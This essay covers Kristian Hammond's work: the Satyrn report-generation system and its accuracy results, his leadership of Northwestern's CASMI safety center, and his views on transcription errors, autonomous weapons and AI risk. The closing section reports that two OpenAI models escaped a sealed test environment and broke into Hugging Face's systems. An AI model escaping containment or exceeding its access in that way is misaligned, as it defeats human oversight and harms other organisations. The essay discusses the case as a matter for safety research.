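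Hammond's group at Northwestern tried to combine the two approaches in a system called Satyrn. *SATYRN* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024), which lists Hammond as the last of seven authors, calls the method "analytics augmented generation." The name plays on retrieval augmented generation, a common technique in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model as source material. Satyrn instead gives the model facts it has computed from a database.

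To set up Satyrn for a new dataset, someone writes a short description called a ring. In the paper's example, the ring covers wildfires and states. It lists the attributes of each, such as a fire's size and year, gives each attribute's type and records how the database tables connect. The types determine which operations make sense, so Satyrn can average numbers but not names.

A user might then ask for a report ranking California against other states by average wildfire size. For each type of report, Satyrn has a blueprint, a fixed list of the analyses needed, with blanks for the subject and the measure. It fills in the blanks, translates the resulting plans into database queries and runs them. Templates turn the results into plain factual sentences, which a language model uses to write the report. Like the angles in Quill, the blueprint determines which facts matter, but the user picks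 it in advance, whereas in Quill the data determined which angles applied.

The researchers generated 200 reports of three types, on subjects from healthcare to criminal justice, and checked more than 3,200 claims against the data. They compared Satyrn with GPT-4 working from memory and with Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool in which GPT-4 wrote and ran code to analyze the files. They also tested a version of Satyrn that gave the model tables of results instead of sentences. The percentages below are shares of all claims.

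| Method | Model | Supported | Contradicted | Not inferable from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 42% |
| Code Interpreter | GPT-4 | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Satyrn, tables | Mistral-7B | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Satyrn, tables | GPT-4 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Satyrn, sentences | Mistral-7B | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Satyrn, sentences | GPT-4 | 86% | 1% | 13% |

The systems also made different kinds of errors. GPT-4 without data mostly made unsupported claims, and many of its sentences were vague or had placeholders instead of numbers. Code Interpreter had the data but often analyzed them wrongly, so a third of its claims contradicted the data. GPT-4 already reached 83% with Satyrn's tables, which suggests that most of its gain came from having Satyrn do the analysis instead of the model. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, evidently had trouble reading the tables. It improved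 by 34 points when it received sentences instead, and did about as well as GPT-4.

The comparison has several limitations. Two of the researchers graded each report, although their grades agreed closely. They checked the reports against the facts Satyrn had computed, and went back to the data where a competing system's report disagreed. File limits kept Code Interpreter out of three of the eight subjects. The researchers had also written Satyrn's blueprints specifically for these three types of report, while Code Interpreter had to work out the analysis from a description. The scores come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to how far later models would fall short without help.

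Even when given the right facts, the models added claims that the data did not support, and more than a tenth of what Satyrn wrote failed the check. Quill's phrase routines left much less room for such claims, but they required a lot of manual work. Sterbentz and colleagues planned to add automatic checking of the finished reports. They also wanted users to be able to request reports in ordinary language, since Satyrn accepted only structured requests.

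## Directing CASMI, and Hammond's public views on AI risk

Two years before the Satyrn paper appeared, Hammond had taken a job concerned with what happens when people rely on systems that make such errors. He became executive director of the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), which Northwestern and Underwriters Laboratories announced on February 15, 2022. Underwriters Laboratories, a nonprofit whose name many people know from the safety marks on electrical goods, is now called UL Research Institutes. It committed $7 million over three years through its Digital Safety Research Institute (Underwriters Laboratories, 2022) and would lead the center jointly with Northwestern, which hosted it.

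The two institutions had worked together since 2020, mapping how machine learning affects health and safety. Hammond said the new center should "go beyond platitudes" and work out what it means for these technologies to be safe in practice. That is harder for software than for a toaster, which does much the same thing in every kitchen. A speech-to-text program may be harmless in one workplace and dangerous in another.

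### Facts first, then judgment

CASMI's evaluation framework therefore has two phases. According to CASMI's website, evaluators first establish facts about three things:

- the data, including where developers got them and what they did to them;
- the main algorithms and how developers applied them;
- the way the system interacts with its users.

They ask only afterward how a system with those properties affects a particular field's goals and values. People who disagree about values may still agree on the facts, and the same facts can lead to different verdicts in different fields. The phases can't be wholly separate, though, because evaluators need some idea of what matters in a field before they know which facts to collect.

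Medical notes are a good test of the framework. Hammond discussed hospitals that use programs such as OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe consultations in a December 2024 comment, *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them*. He did not mention the framework, but most of his points fit it.

He said nothing about the training data. An evaluator would want to know whether the recordings included the accents, drug names and long pauses found in real medical consultations.

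Hammond described two kinds of error that the algorithms make. A program may match a sound to the wrong word, or it may fill a silence by guessing from the context and adding words that nobody spoke. Software that summarizes the transcript can then repeat these errors or add its own. Hammond called Whisper's error rate "small but significant." Engineers and researchers told Fortune (2024) that they had never seen another AI transcription tool invent so much text. Developers had downloaded one recent version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in a month. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues examined the harm from such inventions. They still rated the program as state of the art, so a good overall score is little protection against this harm.

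The doctor is supposed to read the transcript and correct it, but Hammond doubted that doctors would keep doing this. People get used to systems that are usually right, he wrote, and "our checks on them fade over time."

The second phase is to weigh all this against the goals of medicine. Suppose a doctor stops talking to listen to a patient's chest, and the program fills the gap with a sentence about a penicillin allergy. Someone would cut that line from a podcast transcript, but in a medical record it could keep the patient from getting the right drug years later, because a doctor who wasn't in the room would have no reason to doubt it. But the software also saves doctors time, which matters to patients too. So do transparency and patient autonomy, which Elsayed (2026) lists among the risks in *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, concluding that hospitals have adopted these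 systems faster than anyone has come to understand them.

Hammond's remedy was to run several systems together and involve people at key points, where they would have real work to do. If two programs gave different results for a silence, the doctor would at least know where to look. But programs trained on similar recordings may make the same mistake, and careful checking takes some of the time the hospital was trying to save. He gave no figures for how quickly doctors stop checking, so that part of his case is plausible but not demonstrated.

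### Projects, incidents and an award

CASMI funded research at Northwestern and other universities. The first projects began at six universities in spring 2022. In February 2023 the center announced $2.2 million for eight more projects at seven institutions. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Partnering to Fund New Research* described the funding as a step toward a safety science for AI.

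CASMI summarizes the results on its news page. One team used eye-tracking equipment to collect gaze data from 11 people with disabilities and concluded that designers could probably make assistive devices smoother to control. With so few participants, the finding mainly justifies a larger trial. Another team studied a common machine learning technique meant to improve accuracy and found it more likely to worsen fairness for historically disadvantaged groups, an effect that average accuracy alone would not reveal.

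A third project studied how people search for mental health information when they can't easily get care. They cycle through both search engines and social media, so a safety check on only one would miss part of what they see. Other researchers built a "Human Impact Scorecard" to measure an AI system's effect on well-being, which is close to the second phase of the framework.

CASMI also supported the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near harms that accepts reports from anyone. In March 2023 the database held more than 2,400 reports on more than 400 incidents. CASMI backed a conference track on AI incidents and gave its first paper award to three Purdue researchers, Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, for a database of political deepfakes.

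Hammond told Morris that he values this kind of work because nobody can prevent a harm without first identifying and describing it. Such a database can show developers what has gone wrong before, but not how often things go wrong, because nobody counts the uses that caused no trouble. It also misses any harm that nobody notices, which might include the invented allergy.

The center also tried to influence federal standards. In October 2023 it led a workshop in Washington on extending the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk guidance to cover the social settings in which people use AI.

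CASMI won a Chicago Innovation Award in November 2024, after two years as a top-100 finalist. It was one of 22 winners from 350 nominations. UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* says the award recognized CASMI's work to build safety into AI.

### After the first three years

The original $7 million commitment would have run out around February 2025. CASMI's news page carried ten items in August 2024, many of them short comments by Hammond on the week's headlines. In July 2026, the newest items on the page were from December 2024.

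Other evidence suggests that the center still existed. Hammond told Morris for her fall 2025 profile that CASMI "is funding a dozen projects." In June 2026 the center's website still named UL Research Institutes as its sponsor, and *Inside Our Program*, a Northwestern Engineering page for the master's program in AI, still listed Hammond as CASMI's director. These pages are weak evidence, because an abandoned website can stay online unchanged. The sponsor's side of the partnership did survive, since UL Research Institutes announced a new head of its Digital Safety Research Institute on November 2, 2026.

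There seems to be no public notice that UL renewed or ended the funding. CASMI most likely continued in 2025 on a smaller scale, perhaps finishing projects it had already funded, and stopped publicizing its work at about the time the first term ended. Hammond's statement about a dozen projects is the best evidence that CASMI did not close before fall 2025. There is no comparable evidence for late 2026.

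### The human in the loop

Hammond's doubt about relying on doctors to check transcripts also appears in his comments on war. In April 2024, his *Use of AI in War* responded to reports on two Israeli systems, Lavender, which suggested people as targets, and Gospel, which suggested buildings. Defenders of such systems stress that a person makes the final decision, but Hammond replied that the systems exist to make targeting faster and that the person ends up "rubber stamping" the suggestions. He proposed asking whether a system's design makes it easy or impossible to accept its output without thinking. He hedged his claims about what happened in practice because he was relying on press reports.

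Ten years earlier, in 2014, he had belonged to an expert group on autonomous weapons at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which met for three days that March. Governments were arguing over where on a scale from remote control to full autonomy a weapon should count as autonomous. UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) suggested that they instead ask which functions a machine performs by itself, and under what conditions. For example, a weapon might navigate by itself while a person chooses the target.

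The paper lists seven variables to consider and credits the list to an unpublished paper by Hammond called "Autonomous Agents." One is whether a machine sets its own goals and whether anyone approves its plans before it acts. Another is how precisely people communicate with it, since a vague order leaves more for the machine to interpret. The other five are the machine's predictability, its depth of reasoning, its sensors, the limits on where it operates, and the actions available to it.

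Together, these variables explain why some autonomous weapons alarm people more than others. Navies have used automatic defenses against incoming missiles for over thirty years with little debate, because these systems shoot at objects rather than people and there is little else nearby to hit. UNIDIR expected a similarly independent system to be judged very differently in a city full of civilians. The institute took sole responsibility for the paper and recommended no policy, so the paper does not show whether Hammond favored a ban.

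### Likely answers and true ones

Hammond's main complaint about chatbots is that they look for the most likely answer instead of the right one. He told Morris that early chatbots might give George Clooney's age as 36 because so much of the writing about Clooney dated from the height of his fame. In March 2025 Hammond asked an AI search engine about a partial solar eclipse that he had heard might be visible early one morning. The reply was that the moon would cover 82% of the sun that afternoon, but this described the previous year's eclipse, which had received more coverage. He became suspicious only because the news had not mentioned such an eclipse.

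He worries more that people will stop noticing. In Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024), he starts with the suggested replies in a texting app. Someone who keeps tapping "yes" because it is quick eventually makes fewer decisions about what to say. Hammond grants that this is not a crisis, but he thinks the same habit across many systems makes communication more standardized and narrows people's view of the world. Personalized news feeds also give neighbors different pictures of their community, which makes it harder for them to cooperate. He told Morris that the loss of critical reasoning is "the worst thing imaginable."

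Despite the danger, Hammond looks forward to using AI to improve teaching in Northwestern Engineering's *The Future of AI-Enhanced Education*. He wants systems that draw users into a question and, where people disagree, show several points of view. His group had tried this around 2000 with Point/Counterpoint. His evidence for the danger is anecdotal. It makes the worry reasonable but doesn't show how much ability people lose, or whether better design would prevent the loss.

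He also told Morris that chatbots "aren't reasoning. They just hold words together." Later results have made this look wrong. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a decades-old problem. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how quickly a computer can multiply very large matrices, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

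The eclipse error came from repeating what many people had written. A proof that nobody had found before cannot be produced that way, because it takes a long series of steps, each following from the earlier ones. If reasoning means producing such a series, these systems reason. Someone might reserve the word for a process like human thought, and the proofs would not settle whether the systems have one, but Hammond was using the point to explain why chatbots get things wrong.

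His earlier positions were less absolute. The UNIDIR list treats depth of reasoning in machines as a matter of degree. In October 2024 he published *OpenAI's Strawberry Project Bridges the Gap Between Conversation and Reasoning*, a comment on a new OpenAI model. That July, he had told *The New York Times* that chatbots were bad at math because they were "never designed to do it." This was a fair description of chatbots at the time, but it became less accurate over the next two years.

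The proofs do not refute the narrower claim that a system can give a common answer in place of a true one. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but there may be no such check for an answer about today's news. Hammond's worry about human reasoning becomes stronger if the machines reason well, because people then have better reason to leave the thinking to them.

### Everyday harms and loss of control

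On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading researchers. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," it read, as quoted in Noema, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hammond called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a "distraction," according to 10News. He wanted immediate regulation of systems that are biased or addictive, cause depression, or talk people into things they don't want to do. He also complained that technology executives asked for regulation but declined to do what it would require, such as explaining how they trained their systems.

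A week earlier, he had told WTTW News that there were many harms "we could actually address immediately, but we don't" (*Tech Leaders, Policy Makers Weigh Both Risks and Potential*). According to an October 2023 CBS News headline, he called most scenarios of AI domination "quite stupid."

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable systems could pose extreme risks but, like Hammond, puts present harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. That argument is stronger than Hammond's charge of distraction, which assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. He offered no evidence for this in these interviews, and lawmakers could regulate both addictive apps and dangerous experiments in the same year.

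He has not always dismissed the larger danger, either. In June 2024 former OpenAI employees published a letter asking for protection for people who warn about AI. Hammond wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected it to cover the "real dangers," and listed bias and inequality, misinformation, and "the risk of losing control over autonomous systems." He did not say whether he meant a weapon, a car or something more powerful, so the phrase is only weak evidence of his views on the larger danger, but he did include loss of control among the problems to work on now.

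Hammond criticized the letter's signers for writing about nondisclosure agreements instead of the dangers, and said they should have spoken out first. He admitted that they might lose everything by doing so, which is a good reason to want legal protection first. He also conceded that such protection was necessary.

Hammond does not appear to have made a direct public statement on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The nearest thing is an interview from his Narrative Science years, which NBC Bay Area reported in *Chances of a Robotic Takeover Pretty Slim Says Computer Scientist*. He compared fear of AI to fear of one's own children, who "might grow up and be smarter than you" and turn violent, though he called the odds "pretty slim." He said the way to prevent it was to tell them not to and to give them an environment where it would be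 very hard. He was talking about the chance of a violent takeover, and did not say whether or when machines would become smarter than people.

Hammond's views on the events of 2026 also do not seem to be on record. On September 14, ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026) reported the opinions of experts at Northwestern and the University of Chicago. It quoted Hank Hoffmann and Dan Linna, but not Hammond.

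The case against his ordering grew stronger that year. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told AIhub (2026) that such models "should be considered rogue AI in some sense." He compared them to a program that damages a user's files before anyone can stop it, which requires no malice. In an interview, Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan went further and called AI's threat to humanity legitimate (MacGregor, 2026, *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity*).

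The escape was far from a takeover, and Hammond could fairly say that it calls for ordinary safety engineering. But his reassurance in the NBC interview depended on the environment containing the system, and this one did not. CASMI's approach has a related difficulty. It studies past harms to prevent future ones, which works for faulty transcripts and biased software because people survive the first failure and can learn from it. If a loss of control were severe enough, there might be no second chance, and safety researchers would have to act before the database contained any such case.
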